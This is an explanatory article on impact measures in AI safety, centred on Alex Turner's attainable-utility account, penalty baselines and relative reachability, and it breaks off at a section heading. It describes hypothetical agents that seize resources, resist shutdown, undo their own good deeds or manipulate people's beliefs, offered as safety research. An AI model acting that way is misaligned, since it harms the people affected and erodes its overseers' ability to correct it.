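# Impact as a change in an agent's own power to achieve goals

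## What problem is a measure of impact meant to solve?

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule that puts a number on how much an action changes things. Designers can subtract this number from the score an AI agent earns for its task, so that the agent does the job while leaving most other things alone. Researchers have proposed several measures since the mid-2010s, and they disagree over what "changing things" should mean. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, gave an unusual definition in a series of posts, *Reframing Impact* (2019). He counts an event as impactful when it changes what an agent can achieve, regardless of how much it changes the physical world. He therefore proposed making AI safe by letting an agent pursue its goal but penalizing it for becoming more able to achieve that goal.

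The underlying problem can arise without an advanced machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose designers reward it for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. Because the reward depends only on the box, it implicitly gives everything else in the room zero value. Knocking the vase over doesn't reduce the reward, and the direct route saves a little time, so the robot will probably break the vase even if nothing malfunctions.

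*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers the same mistake in a far more powerful agent. A weak system with the goal of making paperclips improves a production line, but a very capable one could make more by taking control of the Earth's resources for mass production and then starting on the other planets. Shutting down the internet would satisfy "filter the spam in this account", and killing the patient would satisfy "cure this person's cancer", since that destroys the cancer cells too. These thought experiments assume an agent that pursues the literal goal as hard as it can.

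Designers can add the missing items to the goal, but the list has to grow with the agent's abilities, because a more capable agent can bring about outcomes that nobody thought to exclude. If they deduct points for the broken vase, they must also think of the shorted electrical socket and the damaged wall. For the paperclip maker, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then one against making them less happy or less free. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) grant that lists can be good enough for an agent in a narrow setting, but object that lists take a lot of human effort and are unlikely to keep up as settings become more varied.

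People still use a kind of list. Language-model agents reach outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the specification treats these marks as advisory. The marks are also coarse, since a tool that deletes files carries the same mark whether the agent uses it on a scratch file or on a company's only copy of its accounts.

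An impact penalty replaces the list with a single general term:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{impact}$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the weight of impact relative to the task. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think one impact term might replace many separate clauses. First, side effects are similar across tasks. For example, neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture. Second, the present state of a room or a city already reflects human preferences to some extent, so a careless change is more likely to make it worse than better.

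Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why one would penalize large effects rather than forbid them. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much the owner wants it. With a penalty, the robot avoids the vase because walking through it would save only a few seconds, but it still makes the omelette because the reward is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the task reward should have an upper limit that is fairly easy to get near, so that the agent cannot offset the penalty for an enormous impact with an even larger reward.

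Subtracting a penalty can also make an agent less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for other agents, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. When the experimenters penalized favours that hurt the absent team, the rate of harm in the cases designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters knew beforehand which harm to penalize, whereas a general impact measure has to work without that knowledge.

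### Rewards, policies and values

Turner's formulas use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ (say, the positions of the robot, the box and the vase), and the agent takes an action $a$. One possible action, written $\varnothing$, is to do nothing. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking that action in that state. It is the designers' attempt to write down the task, and they can get it wrong. The world then moves to a new state $s'$, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

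Later rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at every step, for ever:

- starting now: $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$
- starting one step later: $0.9 \times 10 = 9$

The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the discounted total that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows the best policy for $R$. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first move fixed: the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as well as it can afterwards. In symbols,

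$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the states that might come next. Suppose that pressing a button starts the stream of rewards above. Pressing it now has an action value of 10. Doing nothing has an action value of 9, because the agent can still press the button a step later. The optimal value of the state is the larger of the two, 10.

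Both quantities concern what the agent could get, which may be very different from what it will get. A robot that only ever carries boxes still has an optimal value for the goal of smashing vases, and that value drops when the last vase is gone. Turner calls a goal's optimal value its attainable utility.

### What to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues split every impact penalty into two choices, a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. A bad baseline gives the agent new reasons to do harm.

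The simplest baseline is the state of the world at the start. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for departures from that state will resist any change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues later built a toy version, a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and the sushi is not in its way. Under a starting-state penalty, it takes the dish off the belt anyway, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

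Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact by comparison with a world in which the agent was never switched on. The customer now gets to eat, since that would have happened anyway, but there is a new problem. If a vase on the belt is about to fall and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it, the agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host, Daniel Filan, gave a grimmer example in which an agent cures cancer, then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

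Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, move the comparison to the present moment. At each step the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is safe, the baseline contains a safe vase and the agent has no reason to break it. This one-step comparison is the inaction baseline on which Turner's later proposal rests. (Both papers call it "stepwise inaction" and keep the plain name "inaction" for the world in which the agent never acted.)

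Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step also has problems. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so a comparison at that point shows no damage. Krakovna and colleagues instead project both worlds forward, one where the agent acted and one where it did nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and compare them at every step. A harder case came up on the AXRP podcast. An agent opens the door of a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the agent is penalized for closing the door, because that departs from the baseline. Turner had wanted the baseline to include the world's response to the agent, because that response might be a human stepping in to correct it. He conceded that the formula treats the human and the wind alike, and said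 that he did not yet know how to fix this.

Doing nothing can also be harmful, as Amodei and colleagues point out with the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. In the same interview, Turner defends inaction on the grounds that in many settings an idle agent just sits there and its designers can still give it a better goal. He expects impact measures to do badly where the agent must make irreversible choices quickly.

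### What to count

The first measures counted differences between states of the world. The results depend heavily on how one describes a state. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to overcome this problem by describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would penalize the agent if switching it on noticeably changed the probability of any combination of values. They hoped that no agent could take over the world without disturbing some of these variables. Using probabilities should also keep unpredictable effects from counting as high impact, such as when the agent's choice of breakfast for one capricious voter tips a very close election.

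A second group of measures is based on which states the agent can still reach. In the crude version, the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, the average loss of reachability over all states. If the agent could have reached all 100 states had it done nothing, and its action puts 10 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is $10/100 = 0.1$. Under this measure, pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, gets a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall.

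Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner first put forward in 2018 and went on testing until 2020, counts goals where relative reachability counts states. The designers pick some auxiliary goals, reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ that the agent never pursues and that serve only as gauges, and the agent then receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

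Each term measures how much action $a$ changes the agent's ability to achieve goal $R_i$, compared with doing nothing, and the scale (usually the sum of the $Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$) keeps the penalty independent of the units of reward. The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, and Turner and colleagues argue that this would let an agent avoid shutdown without penalty, since staying on only adds to its abilities. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough, which fits the everyday observation that an accident that is bad for one project tends to be bad for many others.

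### What Turner set out to do

Turner already had the AUP formula and some results when he began *Reframing Impact*, but the sequence starts from the beginning. Its three parts cover why some things strike people as big deals, why capable goal-directed AI would by default affect people catastrophically, and how one might build agents without an incentive to do so.

In the opening post of *Reframing Impact*, Turner describes an impact measure as the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with a faulty objective "without assuming anything about the objective". The closest alternative he names is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better plans in a trusted pool instead of taking the best one. He objects that someone must first supply the pool and show that it is safe to draw from. His objection to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, is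 that an agent's early actions may leave its designers unable to correct it.

Turner wants a measure of impact to be easy to specify, to give catastrophic plans a high score, and to give reasonable plans a low one. Turner credits these three requirements to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. The first matters because anyone who could write a full account of human values into the measure could write it into the reward function instead, and would not need a penalty.

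An invented example shows how the other two work together. Suppose a reasonable plan has a task reward of 1 and an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan has a task reward of 10 and an impact of 100. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing if $\lambda$ is below 1, and it beats the catastrophic plan if $1-\lambda > 10 - 100\lambda$, which means $\lambda$ is above $1/11$. Between those two values, the agent chooses the reasonable plan and does useful work without great harm. Now suppose a worse measure gives the catastrophic plan an impact of only 5. The reasonable plan then beats it only if $\lambda$ is above 2.25, where doing nothing beats them both. If a measure puts catastrophes too close to ordinary plans, no value of $\lambda$ will make the agent choose the reasonable plan. With a good measure, Turner advises starting with a penalty so strict that the agent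 does nothing, then relaxing it in small steps until the work is good enough.

When a reader asked whether the three properties fully determine a good measure, Turner said he wouldn't go that far, though he expected most measures that have them to be good. By 2021 he had other doubts. He told AXRP that side-effect research has a modest aim, getting a robot not to break things, and an ambitious one, getting useful work from a very powerful AI whose objective is only roughly right. The ambitious aim no longer excited him as much. Even with a perfect measure, competing firms would each be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact than the last, and one of them would eventually allow too much. A penalty also doesn't help if training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers wrote down. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still lists the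 meaning of "low impact" among the open problems.

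## Why define impact by what an agent can achieve and not by how the world looks?

Most earlier measures compared two states of the world, which required a sensible way to weigh the differences. Turner (2019) instead asks why some events strike people as a big deal and others don't, and bases his definition on the answer. In *Deducing Impact*, he draws six scenes, from a traffic jam to an exploding sun, and gives readers fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that explains them all.

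A traffic jam matters a lot to a commuter who is already late, but hardly at all to a driver listening to music in an open lane. The cars are in the same places for both drivers, so the difference must come from what each driver wants and where each one is.

Turner uses the example of an exploding sun to show that impact is a change from what somebody expected. The sun has too little mass to explode, but if it did, this would be terrible for almost anyone on Earth and would not matter to a distant alien. Someone who grew up believing that the sun would explode would be overjoyed to learn that it won't. The same news has no impact on everyone else, because they always expected the sun to survive.

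A reader who tried the exercise put this into a formula. If $u$ stands for how well things go by someone's own lights, the impact of learning that an event $E$ will happen is

$$\text{impact}(E) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid E] - \mathbb{E}[u]\,\big|,$$

the gap between what the person expects after the news and what the person expected before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life with a sun is worth 100 and life without one is worth 0. Someone who is 99% sure of the explosion expects 1, and the good news raises this to 100, an impact of 99. Someone who never feared an explosion expects 100 before and after. Another reader suggested measuring the change as a percentage, but that gives odd results. A fall from 100 to 1 is a loss of 99% and a fall from 1 to 0 is a loss of 100%, yet anyone would work much harder to prevent the fall from 100.

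### The definition

Turner's next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, adds a maze. The player's only goal is to reach a gray tile across a grid of coloured squares, but something makes the tile permanently unreachable. Turner remarks that this feels like a setback only to someone who understands the rules well enough to see what has happened, while anyone else just sees coloured squares. One reader protested that he had lost nothing, because nobody had told him the tile was ever reachable. Turner accepted the criticism. He had borrowed the maze from the video game Undertale and left out the rules because there were too many. The reader's reaction still fits the definition, since he had not expected to be able to reach the tile.

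Turner says that an event has an impact on an agent when it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. The late commuter loses the chance of arriving on time, while the driver in the open lane loses nothing. When Rohin Shah summarized the idea in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of alignment research, he quoted two rhetorical questions that Turner uses to support it. If an event leaves us just as able to get what we want, why would we care about it? And if it makes us more or less able, how could we not care? If both questions have the answer Turner expects, a change in ability is both necessary and sufficient for impact.

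Attainable utility is, in everyday terms, an agent's ability to get what it wants. A reader asked Turner which sense of "wants" he meant, and he answered with a distinction from neuroscience between wanting, which drives behaviour, and liking, which is enjoyment. He thought losing all capacity for liking would be terrible but not the worst thing imaginable, because he also cares about the world beyond his own enjoyment. Losing the capacity for wanting would feel more like brain damage to his ability to plan. Good things might still happen to him, but he would no longer be trying to bring them about. He hadn't settled on one sense, and doubted that he needed to while he was only describing how people react.

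### Ability as the agent sees it

Turner judges an agent's ability by what the agent believes it can achieve, which may differ from what is really possible. The owner of a winning lottery ticket is already rich in one sense, but feels no impact until they check the numbers. Shah gives the example of a burglary, which has a large impact on the householder, who didn't expect it, and little on the burglar, who planned it. If the burglar had doubted that he would succeed, his success would have had an impact on him too.

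The relevant beliefs include beliefs about one's own future conduct. Turner takes this up in the last post of the sequence's first part, where he warns against counting everything a person *could* do. Take a case that came up in the discussion of that post, a sad person with three ways to spend the evening:

| Option | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch television | 90% | 1 |
| Text an ex | 6% | −500 |
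| Work | 4% | 10 |

The best available option has a value of 10. A realistic forecast is far worse, because it includes the small chance of a disastrous message:

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.06 \times (-500) + 0.04 \times 10 = -28.7$$

Now suppose the phone's battery dies, so texting is impossible. The best option is still worth 10, so on the "could" reading the dead battery has no impact. But if the other two options keep their relative odds, the forecast rises from −28.7 to about 1.4. The dead battery is good luck, and a sad person who knows their own habits would probably see it that way.

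This example shows a difference between the psychology and the mathematics. The optimal value $V^*_R$ assumes the best policy, so the dead battery would not change it. But the feeling of impact seems to depend on a forecast that accounts for the agent's weaknesses and gaps in its knowledge. Shah had once told Turner that his definition amounted to using the optimal action values for the right goal, but he corrected himself in the newsletter, writing that the relevant values are relative to what we expect and know.

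The gap matters most for a very capable agent. In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah points out that impact in this sense occurs only when beliefs change. An optimal agent in a world without chance already knows what it will do and what will follow, so nothing it does surprises it. It might take over a continent without any impact on itself, because it expected to do so from the start. A formula for such an agent therefore can't be based simply on the human feeling of surprise. It needs another point of comparison, such as the inaction baseline.

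### The case against measuring the state of the world

Turner had once held the view that he now attacks. In early 2018, he thought of impact as closely tied to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. He makes the case against this whole family of ideas under his screen name, as TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Readers get three minutes to think of events that count as small by the object rule and feel large, or the reverse. Turner's own list includes:

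- losing one's keys, or being locked in a room
- failing a critical test
- losing much of one's memory of past events
- swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable
- ceasing to care about anything beyond the present moment
- heartbreak, severe dizziness and blindness

In these cases, hardly any object changes its kind. The lost keys are still keys, and the locked room has the same furniture. A vase that turns red counts as a change of object under the rule, though most owners would mind that less than going blind. A measure based on particles would register the physical changes that some of these events involve inside a person's head, but it would also register a sneeze, and the number of particles moved doesn't show which of the two matters.

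A huge physical change can have no impact. Suppose something rearranges stars that nobody on Earth will ever be able to reach. This would move far more matter than anything in human history, but it wouldn't change what anyone here can do. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had worked on how people form concepts, gave a similar example in a comment. A pile of money fifty steps away is about equally useful whether it is in front of you or behind you, because you can walk over and spend it either way. If the pile is on the moon, you can't get it, so moving it much farther away, to Alpha Centauri, makes no further difference.

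Ricardo Meneghin, another commenter, was not persuaded by the example of the stars. He argued that the rearrangement is a huge change only for an imaginary computer that compares two complete descriptions of the universe, whereas a real agent works with a simplified model that leaves out whatever is useless to it, such as the air it displaces as it walks. He reasoned that if people matter enough to an AI's plans that it might need to kill them, its model must represent them in some detail, so measuring change inside that model would give a useful impact measure without any extra machinery.

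In his post, Turner replies to a similar suggestion, that we measure our access to states of the world, weighted by how much we care about each state. He thinks this is his own theory "with extra steps". His reply works when the weights come from human concerns, but Meneghin's weights come from the machine's task, which seems to be the weak point of Meneghin's proposal. A robot that only needs to know where the box and the walls are may leave the vase out of its model, so breaking the vase would count as no change.

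Turner's main argument is about a person's ontology, meaning what they take the world to contain. Someone who learns that a car consists of molecules has changed their ontology, although the car drives as before. If the feeling of impact came from a description of the world, that description would either change along with the person's ontology or stay fixed. Turner tries to rule out both possibilities.

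Turner asks the reader to imagine having no idea what anything is made of, but still being able to get through the day, and then receiving a bonus of \$20,000. He predicts that the bonus will feel the same as it would to someone who knows physics. If impact were a change in how a person describes the world, confusion about what things are should also confuse the feeling of impact.

If the description stays fixed, a change of ontology should not change the sense of impact. But some people who take physics seriously go through an ontological crisis, concluding, for instance, that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner had one about two years before he wrote the post, and he remembers being unsure during it what was a big deal. When it ended, his sense of impact returned to normal. His explanation is that someone in a crisis no longer knows whether anything is worth wanting,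 and so can't tell whether an event makes it easier or harder to get what is.

The bonus example is a good argument against measuring impact by counting particles, but a weaker one against using other descriptions of the world. "My bank balance has gone up by \$20,000" also describes the state of the world, and it stays true whatever matter turns out to consist of. A reader, jollybard, similarly objected that concepts like "cat" and "vase" survive a change of ontology by being translated into the new terms. Turner replied that this was a large part of his own point. In his view, what people want from cats and vases guides the translation.

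Sotala gave an example from American law, which used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land, without any upper limit. Nobody needed a more exact rule until aeroplanes existed. Congress then declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, noting that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. The land and the air had not changed, but the old concept of ownership now served people's goals poorly, so they revised it.

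The ontological crisis is harder to assess. Turner wondered how anyone in the middle of one can ask whether a new world view serves their values, when the values themselves no longer seem fixed. Sotala suspected that they mostly stay fixed, because he thought that people's deepest values are feelings, such as feeling loved and safe, and that most crises don't affect the mental processes behind these. If he is right, an ordinary crisis should leave the sense of impact mostly intact, and Turner's own crisis, as he remembers it, would be an exception. One person's memory is too little evidence to show which of them is right.

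Turner notes that an event must change something physical to feel like anything, but many physical changes have no impact. An agent also needs a workable description of the world to want anything. If it treated every situation as the same state, it couldn't tell whether it had got what it wanted.

### Objections to the definition

A reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* couldn't see how its central claim was more than a tautology. If "a big deal" just means something that affects our getting what we want, then nothing else can be a big deal. Turner agreed, but defended the claim because he thought almost everything previously written about impact had overlooked it. He said people start by asking what big deals have in common, but soon turn to thinking about objects such as vases. As a spot check, he opened a blog post on relative reachability, the measure by Krakovna and colleagues. Its first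 paragraph discussed disruption of the agent's environment and didn't mention what anyone there wanted. He said he wanted to lay the groundwork for a proposal about AI, not to amaze readers.

A tautology can be a useful reminder, but no thought experiment can confirm it, because none could have refuted it. Turner also makes a psychological claim that could be false. When he finished the sequence in 2020, he gave a 95% probability that his theory describes how people feel impacted. The traffic jam and the bonus are evidence for this claim only if people could have reacted to them differently, and some of his readers did.

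Slider, a reader of the same post, gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces a destination. Slider called this very impactful because it determines what the driver does for the next half hour, even though no address is better or worse for him than another. Slider also thought that events can be bad without having an impact, if they leave a person with nothing to do differently. Turner replied that the driver has learned something and changed plans, but is no more or less able to get what he wants, and so has felt no impact in Turner's sense. Turner had no objection to studying how much plans change, but considered it a different subject.

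Slider then identified his main disagreement with Turner. He could accept a definition based on *how* we can get what we want, but "how *well*" assumes a single scale on which every change is a step up or down. Some changes don't seem to have a direction. He mentioned the phrase "this is my life now", which people use when things have become different without becoming clearly better or worse. Turner later expressed doubts about the single scale too, saying on AXRP in 2021 that people and their goals are perhaps not well modelled as maximizing one objective. One can always invent an objective that fits, such as 1 point if history goes exactly as it did and 0 points otherwise, but this explains nothing. If human goals don't form a single scale, then a person's attainable utility is at best a rough summary of several things.

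Turner's choice still suits his purpose, because a safety measure that counted changes of plan would penalize an AI for telling the driver the address, or for giving anyone useful information that they then act on.

Another reader tried to separate the feeling of impact from any effect on what we can get. In his thought experiment, you learn that something vaporized a planet of aliens that existed long ago and that you could never have reached. Some of the aliens were happy and others were suffering, and by your own morality the two cancel out exactly. The news changes neither your expectations for anything you care about nor your best course of action, but the reader still felt that this was a big deal. He suggested that the feeling is a rule of thumb that usually tracks our values and our ability to achieve them, and that a contrived case can set it off by mistake.

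Turner answered that under those assumptions the news did not feel impactful to him at all. It felt like learning a new fact, as with the taxi. He added that he was trying to point at a particular feeling from the outside, so readers could probably find edge cases in their own understanding of it that he couldn't easily clear up without access to their emotions. This reply makes the theory rather too hard to refute. If every report of impact without a change in ability turns out to be about some other feeling, the psychological claim reduces to the tautology. The reader's suggestion weakens Turner's position less than it might seem to, because even if the feeling is only a rule of thumb for changes in ability, a designer would want to protect the ability itself.

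The supernova example met similar resistance from Slider, who said that a world that ends without warning would be business as usual until the last moment. Turner was confused that anyone could be indifferent to learning that they and their family were not going to die within a week. Slider pointed to doomsday cults. He thought that when the predicted day passes, the members are puzzled and wonder what to do next, rather than overjoyed to have the rest of their lives back.

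Turner said that the intuitions had worked for the 20 or so people he had shown the first part of the sequence to, but that minds differ. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the early readers were few and the text led them step by step towards an answer. In most of his examples, surprise, a change of plans and a change in ability occur together, so we can't tell which one the feeling follows. The taxi and dead planet examples separate the three, but the reports about those examples conflict.

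In a comment on Turner's post, Daniel Filan asked why Turner relied on intuitions at all. He suggested collecting situations in which an AI might have undesirably large effects and looking for what they share, which seemed to him a better basis for a safety measure than analysing an English word. Turner replied that he used intuitions mostly for exposition, and would have started from test cases if the intuitions had been misleading. He had also found that people who argue over test cases before agreeing on what they want tend to mix up different concerns. For example, one person wants the agent to behave in a certain way because agents that do so are generally safer, while another has a different problem in mind.

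### From describing people to designing a machine

The definition explains why events matter to people, but several commenters pointed out that one can't simply tell an AI to preserve people's attainable utility as they see it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the example of people who believe in ghosts. They may care whether the ghosts are happy, and this affects how well they think things are going. An AI told to keep their *estimate* high could do so by convincing them that the ghosts are content. But nobody can say what it would mean to keep the *real* quantity high, since there are no ghosts.

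Turner accepted the point and added the case of a driver who is heading for a cliff and is about to realize it. Realizing it would sharply lower the driver's expectations of how things will go, so an AI that protects those expectations should distract him. Turner concluded that the formal versions of the idea weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective. His method would instead penalize behaviour that takes power away from people to a catastrophic degree, without asking the AI to protect their expectations.

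Another objection, from the commenter riceissa, is that an AI needs a detailed understanding of human values to work out whether an action has a high impact on people, whereas a change of state seems easier to calculate. An AI that lacks this understanding will either do nothing or make mistakes, and designers who could supply it would hardly need an impact measure, which is why Turner wants one that is easy to specify. Matthew Barnett replied that pursuing a slightly wrong goal with great skill could be disastrous, but using slightly wrong goals to measure impact might do little harm. Turner replied that the theory only describes why people find things impactful, and that the design he favoured would need no progress on learning human values.

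Filan wondered on AXRP why that design measures the machine's ability. When a robot breaks a vase, the owner can no longer display it, and what the robot might have done with the vase seems irrelevant. Turner said the choice was largely for convenience. The designers know which actions the robot can take, but nobody knows how to list or quantify everything a person might do. He admitted that the two abilities can differ. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. So the definition supports measuring people's abilities, and measuring the machine's instead needs a further argument.

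### One environment, two descriptions

Turner criticized world-state measures of impact, but he later proved that, in simple environments, descriptions of world states and of attainable utilities contain the same information. The theorem covers finite, deterministic Markov decision processes with the rewards left out. These have a finite number of states and actions, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

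Once the agent has a starting state and a policy, it follows one fixed path. Turner counts the agent's visits to each state along this path, discounting later visits by $\gamma$, and calls the resulting list of numbers a possibility. In his simplest example, the agent starts in state A and can move to B or C, where it stays forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that moves to B spends one step in A, which counts as 1, and all later steps in B, which count as $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. State A therefore has two possibilities, $(1, 9, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 9)$, while B has only $(0, 10, 0)$ and C only $(0, 0, 10)$.

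For a goal $R$ that gives a reward in each state, the attainable utility is the score of the best possibility on offer:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f} \cdot R$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of possibilities at state $s$, and the dot means multiplying each visit count by that state's reward and adding up. Take the three goals that give 1 point for each step in one particular state:

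| Goal | Starting in A | Starting in B | Starting in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be in C | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who has only this table and the discount factor can draw the whole map. The 10 for being in B when starting there is the highest score possible, so the agent can stay in B, and the same holds for C. The 1 in the top row means that the agent can't stay in A or return to it. The 9 for reaching B from A is 10 discounted by one step (0.9 times 10), so A leads directly to B, and likewise to C. The zeros rule out every other route.

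Turner's theorem generalizes this. The map, the sets of possibilities and the full set of attainable utilities each determine the other two, except for the names of states and actions and any duplicate actions. As in the example, a set of goals no larger than the number of states is enough.

The theorem requires a full table, with every starting state and enough different goals. You can't tell from the column for B alone that A leads to C. A person's feeling in a traffic jam is closer to a single entry, a forecast for one person's goals in one situation, based on imperfect beliefs. The theorem also assumes an agent that acts optimally in a world without chance, so it doesn't show that the equivalence holds for people in real cities.

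Within those limits, the two accounts have access to the same facts, so they differ in what they measure and how they weigh it. The full set of goals even includes keeping the distant stars in their old pattern, which becomes impossible if the stars are rearranged. A measure that gave every conceivable goal the same weight would therefore register that change, just as a measure of world states does. Turner's account excludes it only because he counts the goals of people, and people don't have that goal.

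Relative reachability also measures impact by what the agent can achieve. Dividing each row of the table by its largest entry gives a score for how easily the agent can reach each state, discounted by distance. The score is 1 if the agent is already there, 0.9 if it is one step away, and 0 if there is no route. Averaging the losses in these scores gives a measure of the kind that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. In effect, this measure treats being in each state as a separate goal and weights all the goals equally.

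Whether a change increases or decreases an agent's power can depend on the weight given to each goal. When the agent moves from A to B, its attainable utility rises from 9 to 10 for the goal of being in B, and falls from 9 to 0 for the goal of being in C. Turner proved that such trade-offs exist in every environment of this kind where some state offers the agent more than one possibility. A change can also help one agent and hurt another. If the sea floods a forest, deer become less likely to survive there and fish more likely.

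## How does value impact differ from objective impact?

Some events matter only to agents with particular goals, while others matter to almost anyone nearby. In the post before *Deducing Impact*, Turner distinguishes the two using the Pebblehoarders, robots from the planet Pebblia who value collections of pebbles the way people value kindness or justice. He adapted them from the Pebblesorters of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and made them robots to make their concerns look as pointless as possible to human readers.

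All the pebbles on Pebblia turn into obsidian blocks, which are worthless to Pebblehoarders. For a Pebblehoarder on Pebblia, this is as devastating as seeing the Earth shatter would be for a human, at least if the robot doesn't know that it can make more pebbles. One reader pointed out that the universe holds vastly more raw material than Pebblia does, so the robots' long-term prospects have hardly changed. A human visitor would mostly worry about how the robots were going to behave.

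Next, people learn that someone is torturing humans on the planet Iniron. A human wants to help, however far away Iniron is. A Pebblehoarder doesn't care, because no pebbles are at stake. Even if it were on Iniron, it would think only about how the situation affected its own concerns.

Finally, suppose an asteroid strikes the Earth. This is terrible for everyone there, including any Pebblehoarders, because a robot can't hoard pebbles once it's destroyed. A human on Pebblia would still feel the loss, but a Pebblehoarder there wouldn't mind.

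| Event | Human on the spot | Human far away | Pebblehoarder on the spot | Pebblehoarder far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles turn to obsidian | Small | Small | Huge | Large if it values all pebbles, none if it values only its own |
| Torture on Iniron | Large | Large | Small | None |
| Asteroid strikes Earth | Huge | Large | Huge | None |

An event's total impact on an agent is the sum of its objective impact and its value impact. Turner calls impact objective when it is important to agents in general. Value impact, such as that of the news from Iniron, is important only to agents with goals like one's own. Comparing a human and a Pebblehoarder in the same place separates the two. On Earth, the asteroid has objective impact because it ruins the plans of both, whatever those plans were. On Pebblia, the asteroid has only value impact for a human who hears about it, because the human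 loses people and places they love while the Pebblehoarder beside them loses nothing.

### What the two terms don't mean

"Objective" here means independent of goals, but objective impact can still depend on place and time. If someone finds \$100, the money is useful to them almost whatever they want, but it doesn't affect everyone in the universe.

A reader objected that staying alive is useful to agents in general, whereas cash is useful only in some contexts. On Pebblia, where the robots might trade pebbles for pebbles, a banknote could be worthless. Turner agreed that a resource's value depends heavily on context, because a resource matters because of what it lets an agent do later. So a claim that cash has objective impact assumes an economy that accepts cash.

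Another reader argued that most of the harm to the driver stuck in the traffic jam from *Deducing Impact* is objective, because being stuck is bad for most goals that require getting somewhere by car.

Value impact can include things that are useful only as a means. One reader felt that winning a place on a PhD programme at Berkeley was a big deal, though he didn't value being a PhD student for its own sake. The salary, which would help with almost any goal, was only a small part of the reason. He mainly cared that he could learn more about AI alignment and live near his friends. These benefits served his particular goals, and he still had to do some work to get them. He compared the place to a non-transferable \$100 voucher for a video game shop, which is a resource only for someone who wants what the shop sells.

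Many events have both value impact and objective impact. Turner's example is a promotion, which brings a position the person cares about (value impact) and more cash, which they can use for many things (objective impact). Losses can have both too. A reader was choosing between hosting a meetup and going on a long bike ride when a pandemic ruled one of them out, and he supposed that this had a personal impact but no objective impact. Turner disagreed, because confinement interferes with a great many goals and so has a large objective impact, along with some value impact, such as not being able to see one's family.

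The same reader asked whether a woman who does her clients a lot of good in a badly paid job is giving up personal impact for objective impact. Turner answered that value impact and objective impact only break down the total impact on one agent. If Mary gets a raise and also learns that Bob likes her, the raise has an objective impact on her and the news about Bob has a value impact, and both are good for her. The benefits to the woman's clients count as impact on the clients.

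Nor does "objective" mean more important. A human may care far more about the torture on Iniron than about finding \$100.

### Four goals and three events

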